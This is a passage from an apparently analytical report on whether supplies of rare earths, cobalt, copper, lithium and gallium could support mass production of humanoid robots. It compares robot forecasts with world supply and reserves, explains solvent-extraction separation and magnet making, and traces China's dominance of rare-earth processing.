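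Supply outside Congo is growing, but it has weaknesses of its own. Indonesia raised its output by 29 per cent to 42,500 t in 2025, and the Cobalt Institute expects it to add more than Congo by 2030. Indonesian plants dissolve the ore in sulphuric acid, and three quarters of the sulphur they import passes through the Strait of Hormuz, where a blockade has disrupted shipping. In the Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026), the forecast for Indonesia's main cobalt-bearing product in 2026 falls from 49,200 t to 44,800 t of cobalt, and the estimate of world mine supply is 225,000 t. The institute's figure for 2025 was 270,000 t. (Ewing's is higher, at 310,000 t.)

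China dominates the next step, refining. It produced 79 per cent of the world's refined cobalt in 2025, while Finland, in second place, produced under 7 per cent. A Chinese company, CMOC, also runs the two largest cobalt mines in Congo. A robot maker that wants cobalt from neither country therefore has few suppliers.

### Why a cobalt shortage is easier to design around

Robot makers can avoid cobalt in the battery by using lithium iron phosphate cells, which car makers already buy on a large scale. Ewing notes that these cells hold a significant share of the Chinese market, and Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Hadiri Konferensi Cobalt Institute 2026* (2026) reports that they are still taking sales from nickel-cobalt cells in electric cars.

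Switching from nickel-rich to iron phosphate cells makes the battery heavier. Nickel-rich cells typically store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram and iron phosphate cells about 170, so the cells for a 2.5 kWh battery would weigh about 15 kg instead of 10 kg. The extra 5 kg is about 8 per cent of the weight of a 60 kg humanoid. A designer could instead keep the weight the same and lose about a third of the running time, which matters less if the robot can swap batteries or works near a charger.

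A magnet shortage is harder to deal with than a cobalt shortage because weaker magnets would make nearly every joint heavier or hotter. A battery usually sits in the torso, so a heavier one puts no extra load on the arms. The manufacturer has to change the battery pack and its electronics and perhaps strengthen the legs, but it doesn't have to redesign thirty or forty actuators.

Recycling also supplies cobalt, and met about a tenth of world demand in 2025. Shanghai Metals Market expects China's output of recycled cobalt to grow from about 24,000 t that year to nearly 30,000 t in 2026. The increase would be enough to make nickel-rich batteries for more than 20 million humanoids.

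But giving up cobalt does not end a robot maker's dependence on China. Nikolic estimates that China controls more than 70 per cent of battery-metal processing and cell production, and singles out iron phosphate cells. An American or European company that switches to these cells to avoid Congo's export bans could become more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

### Copper, lithium and gallium

Humanoids need more copper than any other metal except aluminium and steel. *Copper in the Age of AI*, an S&P Global study by Yergin, Pascual and colleagues, gives the same 4 to 8 kg per robot as Nikolic. It calculates that a billion humanoids in operation by 2040 would take 1.6 million t a year, about 6 per cent of current demand. But it forecasts a shortfall of 10 million t in 2040 if supply doesn't expand. A new copper mine takes 17 years on average from discovery to production. Robots would add moderately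 to a shortage that power grids, cars and data centres would cause anyway. Aluminium wire is a poor substitute inside a compact motor because it has only about 60 per cent of copper's conductivity.

Morgan Stanley's figure of 2 kg of lithium per robot almost certainly refers to lithium carbonate, the form in which producers commonly sell it. The battery calculation above gives about 105 g of lithium metal per kWh, so a 2 to 3 kWh battery needs 0.2 to 0.3 kg of the metal, equivalent to 1.1 to 1.7 kg of carbonate. Two kilograms of the metal would be enough for a 19 kWh battery, whose cells alone would weigh more than the robot. Iron phosphate cells need nearly as much lithium as nickel-rich ones, so switching to them to avoid cobalt reduces lithium demand only slightly.

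A humanoid needs only grams of gallium, and neither Morgan Stanley nor Nikolic lists it. Some motor controllers use gallium nitride transistors, which waste less power than silicon ones. A robot with 40 motors and six transistors per motor would have 240 of them, but the gallium nitride layers are so thin that together they would probably contain less than 0.1 g of gallium. The magnets may contain more, since some manufacturers add gallium to NdFeB to raise its coercivity. At 0.2 per cent by weight, again an assumption for illustration, a humanoid's magnets would contain 4 to 9 g. Ten million robots would then need 40 to 90 t, a noticeable amount when the world produces hundreds of tonnes a year, nearly all of it in China.

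## How would millions or billions of robots compare with world supply?

The magnet rare earths sold worldwide in 2024 would be enough for roughly 80 to 95 million humanoid robots if no other industry used any. Manufacturers will probably build fewer than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, which would use very little of that supply. Whether robots eventually need a large share depends on how much production grows, and forecasts of yearly output over the next two decades differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

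### Production in 2026

Nobody has an exact count of the humanoids built in 2026. The research firm IDC put worldwide shipments in the first half at nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other counts for the same months: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The highest count comes from Zhang Feng, the head of a national industry body in China, who said that China alone shipped more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

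The counts differ even for a single company. IDC counts just over 8,600 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, while AgiBot's own figure in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) is 9,700. Much of the variation probably comes from what each firm counts as a humanoid, such as whether it includes a torso with arms on a wheeled base.

If the second half of the year merely matches the first, the total for 2026 will be between about 38,000 and 82,000. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000. Goldman Sachs has raised its worldwide forecast to 75,000. The 50,000 to 100,000 that Argus's contacts predicted in 2025 therefore looks about right, and Adamas Intelligence's "low tens of thousands" looks too low.

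If each robot uses 0.92 kg of NdPr, the middle of Alden's range, 75,000 robots would need 69 t. That is less than 0.1 per cent of 2024 supply.

### The forecasts

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast of annual robot shipments in 2035 about eighteenfold in four years. In 2024 the bank quadrupled its first estimate to 1.4 million (Goldman Sachs, 2024). In late August 2026 it raised the figure to 6.5 million, and its forecast for 2030 from 256,000 to 890,000, according to the Chinese financial journalist 龙 in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. At the start of December the forecast for 2035 was still 6.48 million, of which Chinese makers would ship 3.33 million, according to 金融界's summary, *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026).

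Bank of America is more bullish. Alden cites its projection of 10 million robots a year by 2035, and Huskey and Cook (2026), in *Physical AI, part 2*, cite its estimate that three billion humanoids will be in operation by 2060, 62 per cent of them in households. S&P Global (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids by the middle of the century, while Citi expects 1.3 billion "AI robots" in 2035 and 4 billion in 2050. Citi's category probably includes many machines with far less magnet material than a humanoid.

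A forecast of the total robot fleet must be converted into annual production before it can be compared with metal supply. If robots last seven years on average, as Nikolic assumes, a fleet of three billion needs about 430 million new robots a year to replace those that wear out. Nikolic's scenario of 100 million robots a year in 2040 and 400 million in 2050 is based on the jobs they could do. Nikolic scored more than 830 US occupations on criteria such as physical repetition and the cost of errors, judged 39 per cent of them open to humanoids, and extended the method to 195 countries. The result hardly varied between countries (40.6 per cent, plus or minus 2.2), which Nikolic takes as a sign of reliability. Some of that uniformity may come from applying scores for American jobs to countries where people do the same jobs very differently. The scenario also estimates how many robots could be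 put to work rather than how many customers will buy.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has predicted 10 billion humanoids by 2040. To reach that number from an output of 75,000 in 2026, production would have to more than double every year for 14 years, and would exceed five billion in 2040 alone. Argus reports that Tesla's own target is one million Optimus robots a year, with no date given.

Most of those who publish high forecasts of robot numbers benefit from them. Tesla intends to sell the robots. Goldman's 2024 forecast carries a notice that the bank "may have a conflict of interest", standard wording for bank research, and its August 2026 report came with a list of companies that stand to gain from the boom. Metals research firms have a similar interest. Adamas Intelligence predicts sales of tens of millions of humanoids a year by 2040 in *Rare earths*, an article that ends with an advertisement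 for the firm's magnet forecast. CRU's *Rare Earth Elements Special Report 2026 offering document* lists the effect of humanoids on rare earth demand among the report's topics.

Forecasts can be right even when the forecasters benefit from high numbers. The banks' 2026 estimates for that year were too low, and Adamas points out that electric cars and solar panels repeatedly outgrew even optimistic forecasts. In the same article, Adamas calls near-term expectations overstated and mentions Chinese officials' warnings of a bubble. A forecast for 2030 extends a trend in actual sales by four years, while forecasts for 2050 depend on guesses about what robots will be able to do and what they will cost, which no sales data can yet test.

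### What each level of production would need

The table compares the metal needed for four levels of yearly robot production with the metal sold in 2024, which was 87,000 t of NdPr, 2,700 t of dysprosium and 800 t of terbium. If each tonne of terbium counts as 2.5 t of dysprosium, the two heavy rare earths total 4,700 t of Dy-equivalent. The main figures assume 3.25 kg of magnet per robot, and the ranges in brackets cover 2 to 4.5 kg.

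| Humanoids a year | NdPr needed | Share of 2024 NdPr supply | Dy-equivalent needed | Share of 2024 Dy-equivalent supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 920 t | 1.1% (0.6–1.5%) | 57 t | 1.2% (0.7–1.7%) |
| 10 million | 9,200 t | 11% (6–15%) | 570 t | 12% (7–17%) |
| 100 million | 92,000 t | 106% (65–146%) | 5,700 t | 121% (74–168%) |
| 1 billion | 920,000 t | 11 times (6–15 times) | 57,000 t | 12 times (7–17 times) |

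Goldman's forecast for 2035 would take about 7 per cent of the NdPr and 8 per cent of the heavy rare earths, just short of the second row. Alden's estimate for Goldman's base case, 1.7 per cent of the heavy rare earths, is out of date because it uses the bank's older forecast of 1.4 million robots. Keeping Morgan Stanley's billion robots in service would take about one and a half times the 2024 supply of NdPr every year, and Nikolic's 400 million robots a year would take more than four times that supply. Musk's prediction implies an average of nearly a billion robots a year through the 2030s, which puts it in the bottom row.

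The limit of 80 to 95 million robots follows from dividing supply by the metal in one robot:

NdPr: 87,000 t / 0.92 kg = 95 million robots

Dy-equivalent: 4,700 t / 57 g = 83 million robots

On these assumptions the heavy rare earths would run out first, but using magnets one grade lower would reverse the order. Each robot would then need about 34 g of dysprosium, and the heavy rare earths would be enough for 138 million robots, while NdPr would run out at about 92 million. With magnets one grade higher, the heavy rare earths would run out after 59 million robots.

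The limit may also be lower, because the calculation counts only the metal in finished magnets. Factories cut magnets from larger blocks and send the waste back to be refined. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) estimates that recycling provides 34 per cent of NdPr supply, much of it scrap from Chinese magnet factories. If the 87,000 t includes that scrap, only about two thirds of that total ends up in products each year, and the limit for NdPr falls to a little over 60 million robots.

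### Everyone else's demand

Robots must share the supply with other products. S&P Global puts NdPr oxide demand at 108,000 t in 2025, equal to about 93,000 t of metal. Small motors and electronics, including those in washing machines and phones, account for 47 per cent of demand, hybrid and electric vehicles for 25 per cent and wind turbines for 10 per cent. All robots account for about 4 per cent.

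That 4 per cent is about 13,000 t of magnets, nearly all of it in machines other than humanoids. SMM's figure for industrial robots alone was 16,783 t, so S&P Global's estimate is another reason to think SMM's is too high.

S&P Global expects oxide demand to reach 143,000 t in 2030 and 174,000 t in 2035. The increase by 2030 is equivalent to about 30,000 t of metal, enough for 33 million humanoids. The 890,000 humanoids that Goldman projects for 2030 would need only 800 t. For the rest of this decade, sales of cars and appliances will affect the NdPr market far more than humanoids will. Humanoids' effect begins to grow in the 2030s, but 6.5 million of them in 2035 would still account for only about 4 per cent of the demand S&P Global expects that year.

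Supply looks tighter for manufacturers who want to avoid Chinese metal. Alden calculates that refineries outside China produce about 7,800 t of NdPr a year, enough for some 8.7 million robots. The 3.15 million humanoids that Goldman expects from makers outside China in 2035 would take more than a third of that. Demand from other industries already far exceeds production outside China. S&P Global puts 2026 demand there at about 44,000 t of oxide and production at 12,000 t. A robot maker outside China would have to outbid carmakers and turbine makers for metal long before world supply ran short.

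### The comparison with electric cars

Electric cars are a useful comparison because their makers already buy large amounts of the same metals. Alden calculates that the 21 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids sold in 2025 had 19.4 million permanent-magnet motors containing 30,100 t of NdFeB, after allowing for cars with two motors and motors without permanent magnets. At the high grades Alden assumes for car motors, those magnets contain 1,470 t of Dy-equivalent, or 31 per cent of world supply. That 1,470 t would be enough for about 26 million humanoids.

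This comparison makes the heavy rare earths look less alarming. Suppliers have already met the demand from an industry that was tiny fifteen years ago and now needs as much as 26 million robots a year would, which is four times Goldman's forecast for 2035. If robot production grew to that size over a similar period, there would at least be a precedent for supplying it. But robots would add to the demand from cars, whose numbers are still growing.

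The figure of 26 million depends heavily on the grade of the car magnets. If carmakers had used only SH magnets with grain-boundary diffusion, which contain 21 g of dysprosium per kilogram, they would have needed about 630 t of dysprosium a year, enough for only 11 million robots.

For NdPr the comparison is much less comforting. Alden's 30,100 t of car magnets contain around 7,600 t of NdPr, which is enough for only 8 million humanoids. A boom in humanoids would therefore push up demand for NdPr faster than demand for dysprosium and terbium. (S&P Global's estimate of NdPr use in hybrid and electric vehicles is about three times Alden's. It includes ordinary hybrids, and speakers and air conditioners as well as the motors that drive the wheels.)

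Adamas Intelligence expects robots to overtake electric cars as the largest users of NdFeB by 2040. About 9 million humanoids a year would use the same weight of magnets as the electric cars of 2025, so robots could overtake cars with sales in the tens of millions, even if car sales kept growing. In a separate 2026 note, Adamas forecasts that robots' demand for magnets will grow by nearly 28 per cent a year until 2040, or about fortyfold over fifteen years. S&P Global forecasts slower growth, with demand from robots doubling between 2025 and 2030, or about 15 per cent a year.

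### Forecasts of a shortage

Several analysts use these trends to predict a deficit. Market Index reports that Morgan Stanley's modelling of humanoids shows an NdPr deficit of 13 per cent of the market by 2040 and 26 per cent by 2050. In the bank's podcast, Anand gives 26 per cent for 2040. Either one of the dates is wrong, or Anand's figure includes demand from other industries.

Even the larger deficit, 26 per cent, assumes that miners and refiners will expand supply enough to meet most of the growth in demand after 2030. The bank forecasts that demand in 2050 will be 167 per cent higher than in 2030. If supply stayed at its 2030 level, that increase alone would leave more than 60 per cent of the market unsupplied.

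The consultancy CRU, Nikolic's employer, also expects a rare earth deficit. *Robots can widen the projected rare earth supply deficit* (2026), published by CRU, warns that humanoids could make it larger. That is hard to dispute, since any new use widens a shortage, but how much larger depends on which of CRU's robot scenarios comes true.

A deficit of this kind is the amount by which expected demand exceeds expected supply. In a real market, the shortage would raise the price until some buyers use less or give up and new producers find it worthwhile to start. These forecasts are therefore best read as predictions of high prices and warnings that some products won't be made.

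Some specialists expect too many magnets, at least in the United States. Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute told S&P Global that American demand would be 13,000 to 20,000 t of magnets a year, against announced capacity of 40,000 t, and that many of the new companies would fail. Bloomberg's Jack Baxter also saw a possible glut of magnets in the short term. Yet Baxter and a colleague, quoted in *New rare earth supply falls short of rising global demand*, predict that shortages of rare earths will persist. The two views are compatible, because magnet factories can stand idle for lack of metal as well as lack of customers. If Lifton is right about demand and the factories can get the metal, the 20,000 t of spare American capacity could supply about 6 million humanoids a year, enough for nearly all of Goldman's 2035 forecast.

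### Ten billion robots

The most quoted figure on robots and magnets comes from Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*. By its estimate, ten billion humanoids would take as much NdFeB as the world produces in 186 years at the present rate, and building them by 2040 would require a 93-fold increase in production capacity for robots alone.

The first number is somewhat higher than Alden's estimates imply. Ten billion robots with 0.92 kg of NdPr each would need 9.2 million t, or 106 years of supply at the 2024 rate, and their heavy rare earths would take 121 years. Adamas may have assumed more magnet per robot or a lower figure for world output. In February 2026, Ryan Castilloux of Adamas told S&P Global that 10 billion robots would need "more than 100 times" current production, which is consistent with either calculation.

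Making 186 years' worth of magnets evenly over fifteen years would require about 12 times today's capacity, and an industry 93 times as large as today's could make them all in two years. The 93-fold increase therefore makes sense only if robot production starts low and climbs steeply, so that most of the 10 billion robots are built shortly before 2040. Magnet makers would then have to build most of their factories just in time for the peak, and they would need far less capacity afterwards unless the number of robots kept growing.

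### Is there enough in the ground?

Reserves are the relevant measure of whether the Earth has enough metal, because years of output only reflect how fast the industry works today. The IEA, citing the US Geological Survey, puts world reserves at more than 90 million t of rare earth oxide. China has 44 million t, Brazil 21 million, India 7.2 million and Australia 6.3 million.

That total covers all the rare earths, and most of it is cerium and lanthanum, which are no use for strong magnets. Sales figures are a poor guide to the mix. Magnet rare earths make up about half of the tonnage sold, but recycled magnet scrap adds to their share, and producers have more cerium and lanthanum than they can sell. In the ore itself, NdPr typically makes up 15 to 25 per cent of the rare earth oxide. A tonne of oxide contains about 0.86 t of metal, so 10 billion robots would need:

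NdPr: 9.2 million t of metal = 10.7 million t of oxide, or 12 per cent of reserves

Dy-equivalent: 570,000 t of metal = 660,000 t of oxide, or 0.7 per cent of reserves

Rare earth reserves contain enough NdPr for the robots. If NdPr makes up 15 to 25 per cent of the reserves, they hold 13.5 to 22.5 million t of NdPr oxide, and the robots would use between about half and four fifths of it. That would leave little for a century of cars and wind turbines, and even less after losses in mining and refining.

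The world's reserves might not hold enough heavy rare earths for 10 billion robots. They would suffice only if Dy-equivalent made up at least 0.7 per cent of all rare earth reserves. It can make up several per cent of the rare earths in clay deposits like those mined in southern China and Myanmar, but often only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent in the big hard-rock deposits that dominate the reserve figures, such as Bayan Obo in northern China. If we assume, for illustration, a world average between 0.3 and 1 per cent, 10 billion robots would need between three quarters and nearly two and a half times all the heavy rare earths in today's reserves. Using magnets one grade lower would cut that amount by two fifths.

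### Why reserves can grow

Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies can mine at a profit now. They exclude deposits in Australia, Africa and South-East Asia that geologists know about but can't yet show to be profitable. The IEA describes reserve figures as a snapshot that depends on prices, technology and how each country reports. Its chart gives China 49 per cent of world reserves, while S&P Global gives it about 35 per cent. Myanmar, one of the largest producers of heavy rare earths, is missing from the IEA's breakdown because nobody has reliable data for it, and this omission matters most for dysprosium and terbium.

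Mining companies also have little reason to look for more ore, because reserves of 90 million t equal about 400 years of sales at the 2024 rate. If demand rose a hundredfold, the same reserves would last four years, and companies would have much more reason to explore.

Robot makers could afford to pay for lower-grade ore. NdPr oxide cost about $120 a kilogram in mid-2026, according to S&P Global, so the oxide for one humanoid costs roughly $130. If the oxide price rose tenfold, a robot that Nikolic assumes will cost $20,000 would cost about 6 per cent more. Many deposits that are unprofitable today would be profitable at $1,200 a kilogram. Carmakers and appliance makers would face the same price, and some would switch to other motors, leaving more metal for robots.

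Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* argues that Earth contains enough metal for almost any number of robots, but that mining reaches only a very thin layer of the planet. Adamas thinks robots could help miners reach deeper deposits, though not on the scale that 10 billion robots would require. S&P Global's February article judges that reserves are adequate for strong demand from robots, and considers the years it takes to open a mine the greater difficulty.

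If NdPr is a fifth of the rare earths in the ore, equipping 10 billion robots would require mining more than 50 million t of rare earth oxide. Over 40 million t of that would be other rare earths, mostly cerium and lanthanum, which already have too few buyers. Miners would have to store or dump most of this by-product, and NdPr buyers would have to cover nearly the whole cost of the mine.

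## How does ore become a magnet, and why is most of it done in China?

To turn ore into magnets, producers mine and concentrate it, leach out the rare earths, separate them from one another, convert them to metal, make an alloy, and then shape and magnetise it. China's share rises between mining and magnet production. In 2024, according to the IEA, it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of sintered magnets, the strong type used in motors. Geology explains only part of that lead, because China is strongest in the chemical and industrial work, which companies could do anywhere.

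### From rock to mixed powder

The ore at Mountain Pass, an open-pit mine in California, averages about 6 per cent rare earth oxide, which the mine's owner, MP Materials, describes as exceptionally high. Workers crush and grind the rock to free the mineral grains. They then stir the powder into water with chemicals that make the rare earth grains cling to air bubbles, and skim off the froth. The concentrate contains over 62 per cent rare earth oxide, according to MP Materials' *Bastnaesite Concentrate*. A humanoid with 0.92 kg of NdPr would need about 11 kg of this concentrate, from at least 110 kg of ore.

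The rare earths in the concentrate are still bound in a mineral. Processing plants break it down with heat and strong chemicals, dissolve the rare earths in acid, remove impurities and turn what remains into a mixed carbonate or oxalate. This powder is easy to ship, so one country can mine rare earths and another can do the rest of the processing. The ore often also contains thorium and uranium, which leave radioactive waste that needs long-term storage.

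Clay deposits need no crushing, because the rare earths sit loosely on the surface of the clay as ions (charged atoms). Miners wash them off with a salt solution, whose ions replace them on the clay. They often pump the solution straight into a hillside and collect it lower down. The method is cheap and uses little energy, but acidic liquid can leak into soil and groundwater.

### Why separation takes hundreds of stages

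The mixed powder contains up to 15 rare earths. Nearly all of them form ions with the same charge, and the electrons that distinguish one from the next lie too deep in the atom to affect its chemistry much. The ions differ mainly in size, shrinking slightly with each step along the row of the periodic table. *Controlled Surface Engineering of Chitosan Hydrogels*, a paper on recovering praseodymium and neodymium, reports that the radii of these two neighbours differ by less than 2 per cent.

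Solvent extraction uses this small difference. Operators stir the acidic solution with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a compound that binds metal ions and releases hydrogen ions in exchange. The usual extractants bind smaller ions slightly more strongly, so when the stirring stops and the oil floats to the top, it is a little richer in the element with the smaller ions.

The separation factor is the ratio of two elements in the oil divided by their ratio in the water. Ogata and Narita (2024), in *Separation of Adjacent Light Rare Earth Elements Using Silica Gel*, cite factors of 1.38 and 1.55 for neodymium over praseodymium with two standard industrial extractants. At 1.55, if the water holds equal amounts of each, the mix of the two in the oil is 61 per cent neodymium and 39 per cent praseodymium.

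To get pure products, plants send the oil and the water in opposite directions through a long row of tanks. Each stage can multiply the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by at most 1.55. To draw 99.9 per cent pure praseodymium from one end and equally pure neodymium from the other, the row has to change the ratio from 1:999 to 999:1, a factor of about 998,000:

1.55ⁿ = 998,000, so n = ln 998,000 / ln 1.55 ≈ 32 stages

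With a factor of 1.38, the answer is 43. Both numbers are theoretical minimums for a row from which almost no product leaves, and a working plant needs considerably more.

Magnet makers don't need neodymium and praseodymium to be separated from each other. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, explains that refiners usually leave the two together as NdPr because each can substitute for the other. Commercial magnets contain three to four parts neodymium to one of praseodymium, and the concentrate from Mountain Pass contains them at three to one, so the ore supplies nearly the right blend.

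The plant still has to separate NdPr from the lighter cerium and the heavier samarium, and then extract dysprosium and terbium from the elements next to them. Elements further apart in the rare earth series are easier to separate. *Predictive capability evaluation and mechanism of Ce (III) extraction using solvent extraction* reports a separation factor of 5.8 between cerium and neodymium, which would allow them to be separated in a minimum of eight stages. But praseodymium lies between those two, so the plant has to make the harder separation of cerium from praseodymium. Each separation needs its own row of tanks, and Sanderson puts the total at up to hundreds of stages.

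These rows use a lot of energy and organic chemicals and produce acidic and alkaline wastewater, according to *On membrane-based approaches for rare earths separation and extraction* (2024). The review describes membranes as ready to replace them immediately, which seems optimistic given that solvent extraction still dominates the industry. Better chemistry could also shorten the rows. Ogata and Narita made a coated silica and tested it in a glass column 5 mm wide. Its separation factor of up to 2.8 for neodymium over praseodymium would cut the minimum number of stages from 32 to 14.

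### From oxide to magnet

Separation produces oxides. Makers of glass and catalysts can use them as they are, but magnet makers need very pure metal. To turn the oxide into metal, a step called metallisation, factories usually dissolve it in molten salt and pass an electric current through the solution, which deposits the metal. They can also heat a rare earth compound with calcium or lanthanum, which binds the other elements and leaves the metal behind.

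The next factory melts the metal with iron and boron and pours the alloy onto a cold, spinning wheel, where it freezes into thin flakes quickly enough to keep the crystals small. Mills grind the flakes into a powder so fine that most particles are single crystals. Workers press this powder inside a strong magnetic field, which aligns the crystals. They then sinter the pressed block, heating it to around 1,000 °C, below its melting point, until the particles fuse.

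The manufacturer then cuts the block to size, coats it against corrosion and magnetises it. Grain-boundary diffusion also happens at this stage. The manufacturer puts dysprosium or terbium on the magnet's surface and heats it so that the metal seeps between the crystals. Bonded magnets are cheaper and are made without sintering. The powder is mixed with plastic and moulded, which allows intricate shapes but produces a weaker magnet.

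Rare earths trade much like other commodities up to the metal stage, but magnets are made to each customer's shape and grade. A robot maker that loses its supplier therefore has to find another that can match the part.

### Light metals from rock, heavy metals from clay

Two hard-rock minerals supply most of the world's NdPr. Bastnaesite, which combines rare earths with carbonate and fluoride, is the main ore at Mountain Pass and at Bayan Obo in northern China, the largest rare earth mine in the world. Monazite is a phosphate mined at Mount Weld in Australia and in the coastal sands of India. Ion-adsorption clays, which formed from weathered granite, mainly in southern China and neighbouring countries, are much richer in heavy rare earths than either mineral.

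The percentages below are shares of the total rare earth oxide in each deposit. They come from IndexMundi's *Rare Earth Contents of Selected Source Minerals*, a copy of a US Geological Survey table.

| Deposit | Ore | Lanthanum and cerium | NdPr | Dysprosium | Terbium | Yttrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayan Obo, China | bastnaesite | 73% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | not given |
| Mountain Pass, US | bastnaesite | 82.8% | 15.9% | not given | not given | 0.1% |
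| Mount Weld, Australia | monazite | 71.4% | 23.3% | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| Xunwu, China | clay | 41.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Xinfeng, China | clay | 30.5% | 23.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 24.3% |
| Longnan, China | clay | about 3% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 64.9% |

Robots with today's magnets need both kinds of deposit. Mount Weld ore with enough NdPr for one humanoid contains only about 19 g of Dy-equivalent, a third of the 57 g the robot needs. The amount of Xinfeng clay that would supply the same NdPr contains enough heavy rare earth for nearly four robots.

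### Three tonnes of by-product for every tonne of NdPr

Nobody can mine neodymium on its own. The table gives the amount of lanthanum and cerium oxide that comes up with each tonne of a magnet metal's oxide:

With NdPr at Bayan Obo: 73 / 24.7 = 3.0 t

With NdPr at Mountain Pass: 82.8 / 15.9 = 5.2 t

With dysprosium at Bayan Obo: 73 / 0.1 = 730 t

The last figure is very rough. The Bayan Obo analysis dates from 1982 and reports dysprosium only to the nearest tenth of a per cent, so the true amount could be from about 490 to 1,460 t.

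The by-products sell for little. In 2025, lanthanum oxide sold for about $1 a kilogram, cerium oxide for $1.71 and NdPr oxide for $69, according to the US Geological Survey. The 3 t of lanthanum and cerium oxide that come with each tonne of NdPr oxide from Bayan Obo were therefore worth about $4,400, against $69,000 for the NdPr oxide. Making ten million humanoids a year would add 32,000 to 56,000 t of the two by-products to the existing glut, roughly a quarter to a half of what the world now uses.

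Rare earth metals are mined together, so a high price for one of them may not raise its output. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) gives a 2025 price of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide. A thousand tonnes of mixed oxide from Bayan Obo contains about one tonne of dysprosium oxide, worth $239,000, and 247 tonnes of NdPr oxide, worth $17 million. If the price of dysprosium doubled, the mine's revenue would rise by little more than 1 per cent, which is too little to justify mining faster.

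A dysprosium shortage would raise the reward for mining clay far more than for mining hard rock, because at the same prices dysprosium makes up about two fifths of the value of the rare earths in Longnan's clay, excluding yttrium. (Yttrium was long a cheap by-product, but the IEA reports that its price has risen sharply, so it may now help to pay for such mines.) But China has shut most of its own clay mines because of pollution and illegal digging, and those still open work under government quotas. Much of the extra clay has come from across the border.

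### Myanmar's clays

Myanmar mined over 40 per cent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, according to the IEA, although it produced only about 7 per cent of all rare earths. Myanmar and China together accounted for about 83 per cent of the two metals. Myanmar's mines are mostly in Kachin State, near the Chinese border, and are largely informal, so these figures are estimates. The US Geological Survey works out Myanmar's output from the imports China reports.

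Chinese refineries depend on this supply from Myanmar. The Kachin Independence Army, an armed group fighting the country's military government, seized the main mining area in October 2024 and put a 20 per cent levy on exports. China closed border gates in response. Sanderson finds that shipments in March 2025 fell to just over 300 t, 89 per cent less than a year earlier. Trade picked up in April while the two sides talked, and in October China agreed to reopen the gates to normal trade.

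The American supply stopped in the same year, 2025, when MP Materials kept its ore concentrate from Mountain Pass for refining in the United States instead of sending it to China. China's rare earth imports fell by 24 per cent that year to 101,062 t, according to customs figures that Sanderson cites. China could replace the American concentrate with light rare earths from Bayan Obo, but it has no comparable substitute for Myanmar's clay.

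### A lead that moved down the chain

China's share of all rare earth mining peaked at about 97 per cent between 2005 and 2011. By 2025 it had fallen to 69 per cent, according to US Geological Survey figures, which leave out undocumented mining. Its share of magnet production has risen. In 2005 China made about half of the world's sintered magnets and Japan made nearly all the rest, but by 2024 Japan's share had fallen to around 5 per cent. China's share of bonded magnets rose from about 45 to 80 per cent over roughly the same period.

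These opposite movements are strong evidence that China's ore does not explain its position. The price of neodymium oxide rose from about $25 a kilogram in early 2010 to $340 in mid-2011, after China cut its export quotas. Mines outside China then opened or reopened. Mountain Pass was one of them, but for years much of its output went to China, where the refineries and magnet factories were.

### How China built it

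Mountain Pass was the world's main source of rare earths from the 1960s, and in 1985 China still supplied only about a fifth of the world's total. That year the Chinese government began refunding taxes on rare earth exports, and Chinese output nearly doubled by 1990. Foreign companies also helped the Chinese industry grow. Around 1990 the French firm Rhône-Poulenc could not extend the radioactive waste licence for its plant at La Rochelle, so it moved its extraction work to China sooner. Japanese firms closed plants and traded equipment and technology for Chinese supply contracts.

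Chinese producers didn't pay for much of the damage they did. In 2012 officials put the cost of restoring land around Ganzhou, a centre of clay mining, at $5.8 billion. The city's rare earth industry had made an average profit of about $0.3 billion a year over the previous decade, so restoration would have used up about 19 years of profits. China had no pollution standards specific to the industry until 2011.

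Low costs and fierce competition among Chinese producers pushed prices down, and rivals outside China closed. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* reports that Mountain Pass stopped mining in 2002 and that no American mine produced rare earths in 2010.

Beijing then used trade rules to draw the later steps of magnet production to China. From 1999 it limited exports of raw rare earths, and it later taxed them, but it left finished magnets largely unrestricted. This made the metal cheaper inside China than outside, which gave magnet makers a reason to move there. China dropped these measures in 2015 after the World Trade Organization ruled against them, but its tax system still has a similar effect. Chinese prices include 13 per cent value-added tax, which a magnet maker in China can reclaim when it exports but a foreign buyer of the metal cannot. At the 2025 price of $69 a kilogram,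 the tax comes to about $10 on the NdPr oxide in one humanoid. That is a negligible amount for a robot maker, but it could decide which of two magnet factories wins an order.

China's scale and skill now reinforce its lead. The country accounts for nearly 60 per cent of world demand for magnet rare earths, and a large network of local firms supplies its magnet factories with furnaces, grinders and presses. Cheap energy, land and research grants from the state lower costs further. Companies elsewhere have lost experience in making alloys, handling powder and sintering, and Sanderson counts just one producer of rare earth metal outside Asia, Less Common Metals in Britain. The IEA says would-be competitors also lack good data on how the elements divide between oil and water at each stage of separation. They can't easily buy the knowledge, because China has restricted exports of processing technology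 since at least 2002 and, according to Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*, banned them in 2023.

### How much of it was planned?

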